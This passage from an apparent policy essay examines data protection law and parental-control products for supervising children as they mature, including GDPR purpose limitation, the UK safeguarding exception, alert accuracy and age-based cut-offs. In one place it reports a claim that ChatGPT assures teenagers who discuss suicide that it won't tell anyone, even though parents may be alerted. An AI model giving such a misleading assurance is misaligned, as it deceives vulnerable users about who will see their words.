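Training the model is harder to judge, because much depends on what the model is for. Nell's parents could reasonably expect the training if it improves the breathing alert on the camera they bought, but not if the company sells the model to insurers. Funta and Kohlenz treat training, validating and applying a model as legally separate stages, any of which may change the purpose. They also doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose, since people learn almost nothing from it about what will happen to their data.

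Even if the training is compatible, the company should use as little of the footage as it can. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists ways to do this in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). They include using synthetic data, filtering out certain categories, and anonymising or pseudonymising what remains. The guidelines are a consultation draft about data scraped from the internet, but the same measures would make sense for nursery video.

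The wellbeing score fails on almost every factor. Pseudonymisation can protect a child whose video is one of a million in a training set, but not when the company sends her parents a judgement under her name. The company would need consent for the score, and her country's age limit would determine whether Nell could give it herself. The company would also have to explain why it still had footage of her as a baby.

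A company can try to avoid the test by describing its purposes broadly from the start. If the first privacy notice says that the company uses video "to develop and improve our services", it can argue that training a model doesn't change the purpose. *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026), by the law firm RPC, advises businesses against such catch-all wording, and the GDPR's requirement that purposes be specified supports that advice. The perpetual licence that rawveg found in a baby monitor's terms doesn't exempt the company from the GDPR either, because it only settles what the company may do with the parents' content under copyright law.

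### When the purpose stays the same

The rule misses cases like Nell's location sharing. The purpose of the sharing is her safety both at 9 and at 17, so on Funta and Kohlenz's reading the controller stops at the first step of the test and never considers the five factors, even though several of them would favour Nell much more at 17 than at 9.

The purpose "keeping the child safe" applies equally to a 3-year-old near a busy road and a 17-year-old at a friend's house. Funta and Kohlenz argue that Article 5(1)(b) does not forbid further processing for the same purpose merely because technical or organisational circumstances have changed. This is reasonable, because otherwise a company would have to repeat the test whenever it bought new servers. But a child growing up does not change how the company processes her data, so the rule gives even less reason to restrict that processing as she gets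 older.

More specific purposes would close part of the gap. If a company states that its camera exists to detect whether a baby under 12 months has stopped breathing, that purpose ends on the baby's first birthday. But the company has little reason to be so specific, since a broader purpose would keep more customers. The ICO tells organisations to check regularly that their purposes have not evolved beyond the original ones. A company could pass that check every year until Nell is 18, because the check doesn't take her age into account.

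A broad purpose can also conceal new functions. OpenAI's alerts began with self-harm and now include bans for violent activity. If the original purpose was to warn parents about self-harm, the violence alerts serve a new purpose, and OpenAI has to show that it is compatible with the first. If the purpose was "teen safety", the violence alerts arguably already fall within it. The vaguer the original purpose, the less purpose limitation restrains either kind of scope creep.

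### Necessity, data minimisation and proportionality

Other parts of the GDPR have to account for a child growing up. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. It applies whatever legal ground the controller relies on, including consent. If the purpose when Nell is 17 is to know that she got home, the app needs to send one arrival alert but does not need a map of her evening or a year of past journeys.

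Necessity also matters when a company relies on "legitimate interests", one of the six legal grounds for using personal data. These can be a third party's interests, so a company could rely on the parents' wish to protect their child. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this ground, which it adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, set three conditions:

1. The interest has to be lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time.
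2. The processing has to be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive method could reasonably achieve the interest just as effectively.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the person concerned must not outweigh it.

Whether tracking meets the second condition, necessity, depends on the child's age. A 3-year-old who wanders off in a crowd can't phone her parents, so a tracking tag may well be necessary. At 17, Nell can send a message when she arrives. Necessity also depends on how the company describes the interest. If the interest is to know where Nell is at every moment, only continuous tracking will achieve it, so tracking will always pass the test. If the interest is only to know that she is safe at the end of the evening, a text message will usually do. A regulator should therefore first ask whether a real danger to a 17-year-old supports the company's description.

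The third condition is a test of proportionality. The EDPB tells controllers to consider how the processing affects people and what they reasonably expect, and the GDPR calls for particular care when the person is a child. An app that lets a parent check a child's location when the child is late is closer to what the Belgian teenagers expected than one that reports every movement.

The EDPB tells controllers to make this assessment before they begin, which for location sharing would be when Nell was 9. None of the three conditions requires them to repeat it, even when she turns 13. The Budapest court's remark in the Digi case supports repeating it, because supervision that was necessary at 9 may no longer be necessary. A company with a million users could not study each teenager, but it could review what it collects for each age group. OpenAI already ends parental controls when it identifies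 a user as 18, so a rule based on age is technically possible.

The lack of evidence should also count against the company, because the GDPR requires the controller to show that it complies. If researchers can't tell whether tracking makes teenagers safer, a company will struggle to show that tracking every 17-year-old is necessary. In practice, regulators rarely demand such proof, and many would accept a plausible story about a child who gets lost.

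### General Comment 25

The Committee on the Rights of the Child addressed monitoring more directly in General Comment No. 25 (2021), which explains how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to the digital environment. The Committee accepts interference with a child's privacy only if it is provided for by law, serves a legitimate purpose, is proportionate, keeps data to a minimum and respects the child's best interests.

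The Committee says that nobody should monitor children routinely, indiscriminately or without their knowledge, or, for very young children, without their parents' knowledge. It also says that children should have a right to object to surveillance in commercial, educational and care settings, and that whoever monitors them should always consider the least intrusive means. School software that scans every pupil's account around the clock is hard to reconcile with these standards.

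The Committee also warns that tracking and monitoring tools, if used carelessly, may stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It says parents' monitoring should be "proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities". This standard fills the gap in purpose limitation, because supervision that meets it when a child is 3 can fail it at 17, even though the purpose is the same.

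The general comment is the Committee's authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is hard to enforce because it is not legally binding. A court or regulator can use it to decide what "necessary" means for a teenager, which may be its most practical use. It has less influence in the United States, where many of these companies are based and which has not ratified the Convention. US federal law protects children's data mainly through COPPA, which covers children under 13 and limits how long companies may keep their data.

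### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to someone who processes personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so nobody needs a legal basis to keep a family photo album. For the same reason, Nell's parents can usually watch the crib camera, check her location and read alerts about her chats without having to comply with the GDPR.

The exemption has limits. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover publishing information about people on a website open to everyone. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had put a camera on his house after attacks on his family. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite, and the Court held that this was not a purely household activity. So a parent can watch nursery footage in the kitchen without having to comply with the GDPR, but may have to comply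 if they post it publicly.

Location tracking is less clear, because a teenager carries the phone through public places. The household exemption probably still applies, since a family app records only a family member, while the camera in *Ryneš* recorded strangers. The exemption also has no age limit, so a mother who tracks her 19-year-old son may still be engaged in a household activity, although stalking or harassment laws could apply if she does it against his will.

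Companies cannot use the household exemption. According to Recital 18, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. The GDPR also applies to schools' monitoring software, because schools are not households. At 16, Nell can ask the company to show or erase her location history, but she cannot use the GDPR to make her mother close the app.

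This is a sensible way to keep regulators out of family life. Few people would want an official to decide whether a father may ask where his daughter is. But it leaves the most important decision, how long to keep watching, to people the law doesn't cover. The company has to comply with the law but can say it is only giving parents what they asked for, and parents don't have to justify asking.

Regulating product design is the best way to avoid this problem. Article 25 requires a controller to build data protection into its systems and, by default, to process only necessary data and limit how long it keeps the data and who can see it. Without investigating any family, a regulator could use this requirement to question why an app has the same settings for a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old. Parents could still choose closer supervision, but it would not be the default.

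### The UK's safeguarding exception

Britain has made some new uses of children's data easier. Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, keeps a list of five factors very close to the EU's. But it also treats some purposes as automatically compatible, so a controller can skip the factors. Annex 2 sets out nine conditions for this, including public security, emergencies, crime and taxation. Safeguarding is the most important condition for AI supervision. In UK law, it means protecting a child or an at-risk adult from neglect or harm, or protecting their wellbeing.

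The condition covers processing that "is necessary for the purposes of safeguarding a vulnerable individual". According to the ICO's *Safeguarding compatibility condition*, everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable. An adult counts only if the controller has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support, are experiencing or at risk of neglect or harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs.

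#### Data collected by consent

The rules are stricter if a controller originally collected the data by consent. RPC counts only four routes to compatible reuse for such data, compared with six for other data. The controller cannot rely on the five factors or on the special treatment of research. It can ask for fresh consent or reuse the data to comply with data protection principles. It can also rely on Annex 2 or another law that authorises the reuse, but in either case only if it cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent again.

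In safeguarding cases, this extra protection is weaker than it looks because the ICO considers asking for consent unlikely to be appropriate or practical. That view is right when the person who would have to consent is the abuser, but much less convincing when the data concern a 17-year-old who could give or refuse consent.

#### Recognised legitimate interests

A compatible purpose still needs a legal ground. The 2025 Act created a new one, called "recognised legitimate interests", for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, including safeguarding. The controller still has to show that the processing is necessary, but it no longer has to weigh its interest against the child's. Public authorities can't use this ground when safeguarding is part of their official functions, so a state school would normally rely on its public task instead. Health data and other sensitive information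 need a further justification, and UK law has a safeguarding condition for this too.

Together, these rules can remove two protections that would have helped Nell at 14. A British company that wanted to score her wellbeing from old nursery footage would fail the five factors. But it could claim to be protecting her "mental or emotional wellbeing", which is part of the ICO's definition of safeguarding, and argue that it needed no compatibility assessment or balancing test. The claim should fail, but only on necessity, because nothing suggests that Nell is in danger or that such a score would help her. A company that believed in its product might still persuade itself that the score was necessary.

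#### Arguments for the exception

Children have died after people failed to share what they knew. In 2003, Lord Laming's inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old tortured and killed in London by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner, reported that public services had missed at least 12 chances to save her. In 2022, a national review after the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson again found serious weaknesses in how agencies shared information.

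The ICO gives an example of this kind. A child tells a youth club worker about problems at home, the worker fears abuse, and the club decides to tell social services. The child didn't speak to the worker for that purpose, and the club probably has no lawyer. When the club has to decide quickly, a rule that plainly permits the call is better than a five-factor test. A child could die if the club hesitates, whereas an unnecessary call can usually be put right.

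This is a good argument for sharing a warning, but a weaker one for collecting more data in the hope of finding one. In the youth club, an adult is already worried about a particular child, whereas monitoring software examines everyone to find out whom to worry about. The ICO says that safeguarding can also mean protecting a group with a common characteristic, such as a serious health condition. A supplier might try to treat all the pupils in a school as such a group, but the ICO's examples are much narrower.

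#### Arguments against it

The exception in Annex 2 treats a baby and a 17-year-old as equally vulnerable, although the 17-year-old is far more independent. Until Nell turns 18, a controller has to show only that reusing her data is necessary to safeguard her. After that, it also needs reasonable cause to suspect that she has care needs, is at risk and cannot protect herself, even if her circumstances are the same.

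The law could apply something like the adult test to older teenagers. A school would then need a reason to suspect that a 16-year-old was in danger before it reused her data, and a worrying message would normally be reason enough. The youth club could still make its call, but a company with only a theory about teenage sleep could not rely on the exception.

The wide definition of safeguarding makes the problem worse. It covers preventing physical abuse and protecting emotional wellbeing, which are both valuable, but almost anything a parent or school does for a teenager could count as protecting emotional wellbeing. A school that began recording searches to block pornography could reuse the records to look for unhappy pupils and call both safeguarding. It would still have to meet the necessity test and the other data protection principles, and it should not use the same records to punish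 pupils for swearing.

Article 8A also lets a minister add conditions to Annex 2 by regulation, if both Houses of Parliament approve and the minister considers the processing necessary for certain public interests. A minister can vary the original conditions but can remove only those that earlier regulations added. Because adding exceptions to purpose limitation is easier than removing them, the list may gradually grow.

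### The EU Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The EU is considering its own changes to the GDPR but has not adopted any. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, records in its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) that EU leaders wanted agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, but the data protection part will almost certainly miss that deadline.

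The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it, and that the European Parliament expected to agree its own position in February. The two institutions cannot start negotiating until Parliament has done so. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its work because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided. For now, the five factors in Article 6(4) and the ordinary rules on legitimate interests still apply.

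The most disputed change is the Commission's proposal that the GDPR recognise the development and operation of AI as a legitimate interest. The Council's May draft moved most of this proposal from the binding text into a recital, as Barczentewicz (2026) noted in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. By September, a leaked draft had restored it as Article 88bis. Education unions objected to this in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), saying that technology companies could use pupils' and teachers' data to train AI. The Council kept the article in October.

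Sources also disagree about how far Article 88bis would go. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including decades-old chats, as long as the use was "in the context of AI". Rudl describes the change less dramatically, as permission to train on personal data under the existing legal ground, with a right to object. Under an earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), companies would still have to meet all the GDPR's other requirements and principles. If the final law keeps that requirement, the camera company would have an easier legal ground for training its model but would still have to pass the compatibility test.

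The other change that bears on purpose limitation concerns research. The February draft repeated that further use for scientific research counts as compatible, and made clear that the controller need not apply the five factors. Wyber (2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*) points out that no EU law currently defines scientific research in its binding provisions. If the definition is loose, the camera company could call its commercial model a study of infant sleep. The February draft tried to prevent this by requiring objective signs of research instead of the company's word, and the May version required researchers to be independent and their results to be verifiable.

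The Council rejected a further change that would have helped companies avoid the GDPR altogether. It kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A company could not stop treating the footage as Nell's personal data simply by replacing her name with a code. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the Council had also added safeguards to a proposed exception for sensitive data in AI systems. In the May version, the exception covered only sensitive data that was "incidental and residual". A score of a teenager's mental health would not qualify, because the sensitive information is the purpose of the score.

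## Reducing supervision in steps

Data protection law rarely forces anyone to reconsider supervision as a child grows up, so the decision usually falls to parents. They can switch off part of a function and keep the rest. Nell's parents could stop seeing her route home but keep an alert for when she arrives, or stop reading her chats but keep a warning about self-harm. If they change one part at a time and something goes wrong, they know which change to reconsider.

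### Four scales of narrowing

Families and companies can narrow supervision by changing how much parents see, when they see it, how much the teenager knows about it, and whether a person checks an alert before it goes out.

#### From full content to emergency alerts

Khanmigo, an AI tutor, shows parents the most. Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* explains that they can read a full transcript of every conversation, including the tutor's replies. Because Khanmigo is for schoolwork, those transcripts probably reveal less than a teenager's conversations with a general chatbot would.

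According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents see up to 10 of 16 possible topics from the last 7 days, but no messages or replies. The topic "Health and Well-being" covers both physical health and substance use and recovery, and parents see all the possible sub-topics whichever one came up. A question about a sprained ankle therefore looks the same as one about cocaine. This keeps the teenager's question private, but a nervous parent may assume the question was about something serious.

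Other products show parents how a teenager uses a service but not the content. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) described a weekly email that lists how long a teenager spent on the companion chatbot service Character.AI and which characters she talked to most. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, so those emails now cover much less. When a family adds Google's Family Link to a teenager's existing account, parents can see which apps she uses and for how long, but not her messages, past searches or Chrome history.

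OpenAI gives parents no routine access to ChatGPT conversations. Parents hear about them only through safety notifications, which contain a brief description of the type of concern, any action taken on the account, and sources of help. OpenAI's support staff cannot give parents transcripts either.

Meta's topic list gives every supervising parent a little information each week, whereas OpenAI's emergency alerts give a few parents extremely private information. Most teenagers give up less privacy under OpenAI's approach, and if the alerts are accurate, those who give up more are mainly the ones in danger. In both cases the company's software still has to process what the teenager types, so showing parents less does not reduce the company's access.

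#### From continuous to on request

Location sharing usually runs all day. In a narrower version, Nell's phone would send its position only when a parent asked, and would show her each request so that she knew how often they looked. Her parents could still find her if she were two hours late, as long as her phone was on. This arrangement is close to what the Belgian teenagers wanted.

Parents can read transcripts from the chatbot Khanmigo at any time, while Meta's list of topics covers only the past week. OpenAI describes its notifications as "not real-time monitoring", and parents cannot ask to see more.

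#### From covert to visible

Visible supervision lets a teenager decide what to write knowing who might read it. Khan Academy tells every child who uses Khanmigo that adults can see the chat history. Meta shows teenagers the same list of topics it shows their parents, and advises parents to look at it with their child. Character.AI sends a parent a weekly email only if the teenager signs up and enters the parent's address.

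Visible settings aren't enough if the product misleads people about them. A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's can see which of ChatGPT's parental controls are on. But according to Tech Times UK, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT assures teenagers who discuss suicide that it won't tell anyone. If a parent then receives an alert, the teenager has good reason to feel deceived.

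Parents may learn less once supervision is visible, because a teenager can move to an app they don't know about. She can do the same when she discovers secret supervision, and she then also has a reason to distrust her parents.

#### From automatic alerts to human review

When Khanmigo's moderation system flags a message, it automatically emails the adult linked to the child's account, according to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* Meta and OpenAI have people check self-harm concerns before sending an alert. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes this check as something the company does while it improves its detection, so Meta could drop the check later.

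| Product | What parents see | When | What the teenager knows | Check before an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Full transcripts | Any time | That adults can read her chats | None; alerts are automatic |
| Meta AI | Up to 10 topics, plus self-harm alerts | Last 7 days, or after a flagged chat | The same list of topics | A person reviews every flagged chat |
| Character.AI | Time spent and favourite characters | Weekly | She has to switch it on | The summary has no alerts |
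| Family Link on a teenager's own account | Apps used and for how long | Any time | Google lists what parents can and can't see | Not applicable |
| ChatGPT | Safety notifications only | After a serious concern | Which settings are on | Trained reviewers for self-harm and eating disorders; violence may differ |

A teenager can do little to narrow this supervision herself. ChatGPT doesn't let her change settings that a parent manages, so she can only unlink the accounts. Teenagers above their country's age limit can stop Family Link supervision, but their Android devices then lock for 24 hours. Both companies let her end supervision but not reduce it, which pushes a teenager who objects to one function towards rejecting them all.

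### A rule for keeping a function

To decide how far to narrow, a family can compare each function with the next milder measure. The function is worth keeping if:

**risk × severity × extra harm prevented > costs to privacy, trust and practice**

Risk is the chance that the danger arises, for instance over a year, and severity is how bad it would be. The extra harm prevented is the share of that harm that the function would prevent but the milder measure would not. The losses are also those beyond what the milder measure would cause, and they include the teenager's privacy, her trust in her parents, and practice at managing her own life.

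Suppose Nell, who is 9, shares her location with her parents continuously, and a milder measure would be to text them when she arrives. Suppose also, using invented numbers throughout, that she has a 2% chance each year of being badly lost or stranded, that this would do 1,000 units of harm, and that tracking would prevent 30 percentage points more of that harm than texting. The added benefit of tracking is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.3, or 6 units a year. If its added drawbacks come to 2 units a year, her parents should keep tracking her.

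When Nell is 16, the risk and severity of harm might be the same as before. But she can now read a map and ring for a lift, so tracking might prevent only 3% more harm than texting, a benefit of 0.6 units. The drawbacks might have risen to 4 units, because she has more of a private life and less time left to practise before she is an adult. Her parents should then switch to texting, even though the danger has not fallen.

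No family can measure these things precisely. A worse problem is that a parent who imagines an abduction can set the severity so high that the rule allows any supervision. The best defence is to be strict about how much extra harm the supervision would prevent. A sleep-related death is as severe as a harm can be, but a crib monitor still isn't justified if it adds nothing to safe sleep. Where there are no good studies, parents can at least describe how the function would help when the milder measure failed. For example, a live map would help only if Nell couldn't call but still had her phone, and someone happened to look at the map.

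Supervision functions damage trust more when they cover matters that teenagers consider personal, which is a reason to narrow those functions first. The right time to narrow supervision can also differ by function, since a girl may still need a self-harm alert after she has outgrown location sharing.

### How often alerts are right

False alarms add to the drawbacks counted in this rule. As with school software, they can outnumber true alarms even when the system is fairly accurate, and the imbalance grows as the danger gets rarer. For example, a system might monitor 10,000 teenagers, of whom 1% need help. It flags 80% of those who need help (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the rest (its specificity). These figures are illustrative, since neither Meta nor OpenAI has published such rates for its alerts.

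The system flags 80 of the 100 teenagers who need help. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 14% of the 575 alarms are correct. If just 0.2% of the teenagers needed help, that share would fall to 3%.

| | 1% in need | 0.2% in need |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in need | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 495 | 499 |
| Teenagers missed | 20 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 3% |

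If the software makes mistakes at the same rate, limiting an alert to the gravest emergencies hardly changes the number of false alarms but greatly reduces the number of true ones. To keep 14% of alarms correct when only 0.2% of teenagers are in need, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99%. A company that narrows the purpose of an alert therefore has to require stronger evidence before sending one.

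A program with about this accuracy can work very well when what it looks for is common. In *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, Ip, Yang and colleagues (2021) used software to find teenagers' hospital accounts from which a parent had sent messages. Its sensitivity was 72% to 81% and its specificity 91% to 97%, depending on the hospital. Parents had used most of the accounts, so these figures imply that more than 95% of the program's flags were right. Suicidal teenagers are much rarer, so a program that looked for them with the same accuracy would be wrong in a larger share of its flags.

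#### What human review adds

Suppose reviewers discard 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. If 1% of teenagers are in need, parents would receive 72 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 59% of the alarms would be right. The number of teenagers in need who are missed would rise from 20 to 28. If 0.2% are in need, 22% of the alarms would be right, and the number missed would rise from 4 to about 6.

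Review also intrudes on privacy, because strangers would read the conversations of almost 500 teenagers who were in no danger. That still seems better than sending almost 500 mistaken warnings to parents, who know the teenager and may react badly. But Meta loses some of the benefit of review by telling parents whenever a teenager's intent is ambiguous.

#### Missed and late alerts

Real systems may miss more than one teenager in five. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Common Sense Media assessment in which newly linked accounts produced no alerts, also covered accounts that testers used for weeks. In July and August 2026, testers sent 990 prompts from the account of a supposed 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these prompts called for a crisis resource. OpenAI sent two notifications, the first three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the second three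 days after it.

After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 450 prompts from another account and again triggered two notifications, both within an hour of testing on suicide and eating disorders. Neither included the time of the conversation, and no more came as the testers kept discussing those topics.

These counts don't measure the alerts' sensitivity, because each account represents one teenager and nobody would want a separate alert for every message. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it had committed to notifying parents in less than an hour, and that the longer delay applied only to linking the accounts. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts without alerts had been linked for more than three hours. It also found that some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a first disclosure, so faster warnings are possible. Until ChatGPT's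 alerts are more reliable, parents who stop reading chats can't assume that their child is well because they haven't received an alert.

### What happened when hospitals narrowed parents' access

Hospitals have for years had to narrow parents' access to their teenagers' medical records. Many US hospitals put test results, appointments and messages to doctors on a website called a patient portal. Parents of young children can use a proxy account, a separate login to the child's record. Teenagers can have their own accounts because every US state allows minors to consent to some kinds of care, and because many teenagers would avoid asking about contraception or drug use if their parents could see the answer.

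The change often comes at about 12 to 14, though the age varies between states from 10 to 16. *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* (Granberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules at clinics in St Louis. Parents can get full proxy access until the child turns 12, when they lose it by default. To regain it, they need signed approval from both the child and the child's main doctor.

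#### Parents who use the teenager's login

Many parents get around such limits, knowingly or not. Ip and colleagues examined 25,642 messages from 3,429 accounts belonging to patients aged 13 to 18 at three US children's hospitals. They used software to look for signs that a parent had written a message, such as "my daughter" or a parent's signature. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimated that parents had used between 64% and 76% of the accounts to send messages, depending on the hospital.

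The sample included only accounts that had sent at least one message, and one message from a parent was enough to count. But the method could not detect parents who read the record without writing.

Only 0.3% to 10% of the teenagers' accounts had a registered proxy account. Ip and colleagues suggest that staff may have given parents the wrong login, that families may not have understood the difference between the two accounts, or that teenagers may have shared their passwords willingly. Some parents may also have pressured their children for passwords or logged in secretly. The study cannot show how common each explanation is.

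Parents' use of these accounts declined gradually as their children grew up, but not in the way the hospitals had designed. The software flagged 59% to 64% of accounts at age 13 and 40% to 50% at 17.

At two of the hospitals, teenagers whose accounts showed signs of a parent's use were much less likely to have raised sensitive topics such as mental health or birth control (odds ratios of 0.05 and 0.23). They may have held back because they knew a parent could read the messages. But parents may have been more likely to use the accounts of teenagers who had nothing sensitive to discuss. The samples were also small.

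Not every teenager minds parents having access to their online health records. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review of the research, reports that one US hospital system received no confidentiality complaints from minors. In a survey of 218 Swedish portal users aged 15 to 19, only 7% said someone had opened their records without consent, but 41% wanted to control who had access. Those in poor health were more likely to want that control, although their parents are often the ones who most need information.

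#### Narrowing by type of information

Granberg and colleagues interviewed 51 caregiver-teenager pairs, about half of whom were dealing with diabetes, sickle cell disease or inflammatory bowel disease. Nearly everyone accepted that teenagers need confidentiality, but many caregivers of ill teenagers wanted to keep seeing appointments, laboratory results and medication lists because they doubted that their child could manage alone.

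A complete cut-off at a set age blocks this harmless information along with sensitive information. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS's Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* calls this the "flip the switch" approach. Some clinics adopted it because their software could not easily separate the two kinds of record. When records were kept on paper, some clinics had printed the two kinds on different colours.

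US regulators now oppose blanket restrictions on parents' access to their children's medical records. In HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children's Medical Records* (2025), the federal health department told providers not to restrict access beyond the limits already in law. If state law lets a 16-year-old consent to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection, the clinic may be able to withhold the record of that treatment from her parents, but not her unrelated records. A provider can also refuse access if it reasonably believes a parent may be abusing or endangering the child. The letter did not change the law, but the department has made parents' access an enforcement priority.

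AI companies can learn from this that parents who lose all access, even to things they reasonably need, may get back in through the teenager's own account. OpenAI's refusal to show parents their child's chats protects a teenager only if her parents don't have her password. A family that wants narrower supervision to last should agree that the parents will stop using the teenager's login and will have another way to get what they still need.

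### Age as a measure of maturity

Teenagers mature at different rates, so any fixed age for narrowing supervision will be wrong for some of them. Thirteen may be too early for a girl who forgets to charge her phone, while waiting until 16 would needlessly hold back a more capable one.

Sweden sets an age limit for online medical records but allows individual exceptions. As *Perspectives on Swedish Regulations for Online Record Access Among Adolescents* describes, teenagers can get access early and parents can apply to keep theirs for longer. This is a sensible model for AI supervision. Age would set the default, and a family could reduce supervision earlier or later for a reason specific to the child.

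Exceptions help only people who know about them. In interviews for *Pediatric oncology healthcare professionals' attitudes to and awareness of regulations*, staff who treat Swedish children with cancer agreed that adolescents differ, but some were unsure how the rules worked. One nurse with 13 years' experience recalled parents asking how to keep their access, and could only suggest requesting a printed copy. A company that lets families adjust a default should tell both parent and teenager about the option before the default changes.

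### Judging maturity without more monitoring

Individual exceptions are also difficult because someone has to judge how mature the teenager is. If software made that judgement, it would need more data about her, which would increase supervision in order to decide whether to reduce it. OpenAI already analyses how people use ChatGPT just to estimate their age, and a system that scored her self-control or her choice of friends would need far more data.

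Even efforts to protect teenagers' privacy can have this effect. In *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could detect messages that parents had written from teenagers' accounts. This could help a hospital restore a teenager's confidentiality, but it requires software to read her messages.

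More monitoring would also produce poor evidence of maturity. A girl who behaves well while her parents track her may be mature, or she may be careful only because they are watching. The better test is to remove one piece of supervision and see how she manages. Her parents don't need an app for this, since they will notice whether she comes home on time and rings when her plans change.

Similarly, the caregivers in St Louis suggested that doctors should discuss a teenager's maturity with her family before giving her access to a portal. In that conversation, they can consider her illness, her past behaviour and her own view without creating another stream of data.

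A trial period works for everyday skills but not for rare emergencies. A month without a crisis is almost no evidence of whether a teenager is at risk of suicide, so parents should decide whether to reduce monitoring for that risk based on her history and the advice of any clinician who knows her. They can reduce the AI's other supervision in the meantime.

It helps to agree in advance on what would reverse a step. If Nell's parents replace the live map with a text on arrival, one forgotten text should not bring the map back, because people learning to manage their own lives forget things. If she regularly comes home hours late without ringing, her parents could turn on an automatic arrival alert for a few weeks and then try the texts again.

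## Ending supervision by age, by date or by review

Even if Nell's parents narrow her supervision, the rest will continue until something ends it. That could be a birthday, a set date, or a review that ends the supervision unless someone shows it is still needed. A birthday is the simplest, and ChatGPT already uses one.

### ChatGPT at 18

OpenAI is introducing the automatic end of parental controls gradually, so some accounts don't have it yet. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains the steps, which for Nell and her parents would look like this:

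| When | Nell | Her parents |
|---|---|---|
| About a week before | She gets a notice, and later a reminder. Teen protections stay on | They get a notice too |
| On the day | Teen protections switch off, study hours and quiet hours stop, and she controls all her settings | The link ends. They can't manage her account and no longer get safety notifications |
| Afterwards | She can reduce sensitive content, choose a Trusted Contact or link to her parents again | They may be able to send a new invitation, but nothing happens unless she accepts it |

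The best thing about this arrangement is that the supervision ends without anyone having to ask. If Nell's parents want to continue it, they have to persuade her. Location sharing usually doesn't end by default, which may be one reason about half the parents in the Mott Poll were still tracking sons and daughters aged 18 to 25.

#### The change on one day

The day before Nell's birthday, OpenAI can tell her parents if its reviewers think she is in acute distress. The next day, it will not message anyone she knows about the same conversation unless she has chosen a Trusted Contact. Her risk of suicide has not fallen overnight, and she may be about to leave home.

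The law has to draw the line between child and adult somewhere, and parents have no general right to keep supervising a daughter who has just become an adult. The problem is that she has only a week to prepare, which is too short to find out how she manages without the alerts or to decide who should hear about a crisis. OpenAI could ask her at 17 whom she would want as a Trusted Contact, so that the new arrangement is ready on her 18th birthday. Her parents can also make the change less abrupt by ending the other controls earlier, leaving only the self-harm alert to switch off at 18.

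#### When the age is wrong

A company can end supervision on a user's birthday only if it knows the date. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI can use an age that the user has given or verified, or predict her age from how she uses the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI acknowledges that its predictions are sometimes wrong.

Those mistakes are likely to be most common near 18, because 17- and 18-year-olds behave much alike. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of two years, and everyone who appears to be 18 or over gets the adult version. About 2% of 14-year-olds would pass as adults, compared with 40% of people aged 17 and a half. And 40% of people aged 18 and a half would be mistaken for under-18s.

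The company could wait until someone appeared to be at least 20. Then only 11% of those aged 17 and a half would lose their protections too early, but 77% of those aged 18 and a half would still be in the teenage version. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only better information about age reduces both.

The two errors are not equally easy to correct. An adult whom ChatGPT treats as a teenager has a good reason to verify her age, although she must give the company more information about herself to end the supervision. Until she verifies her age or unlinks her account, any parent still linked to it could keep receiving alerts.

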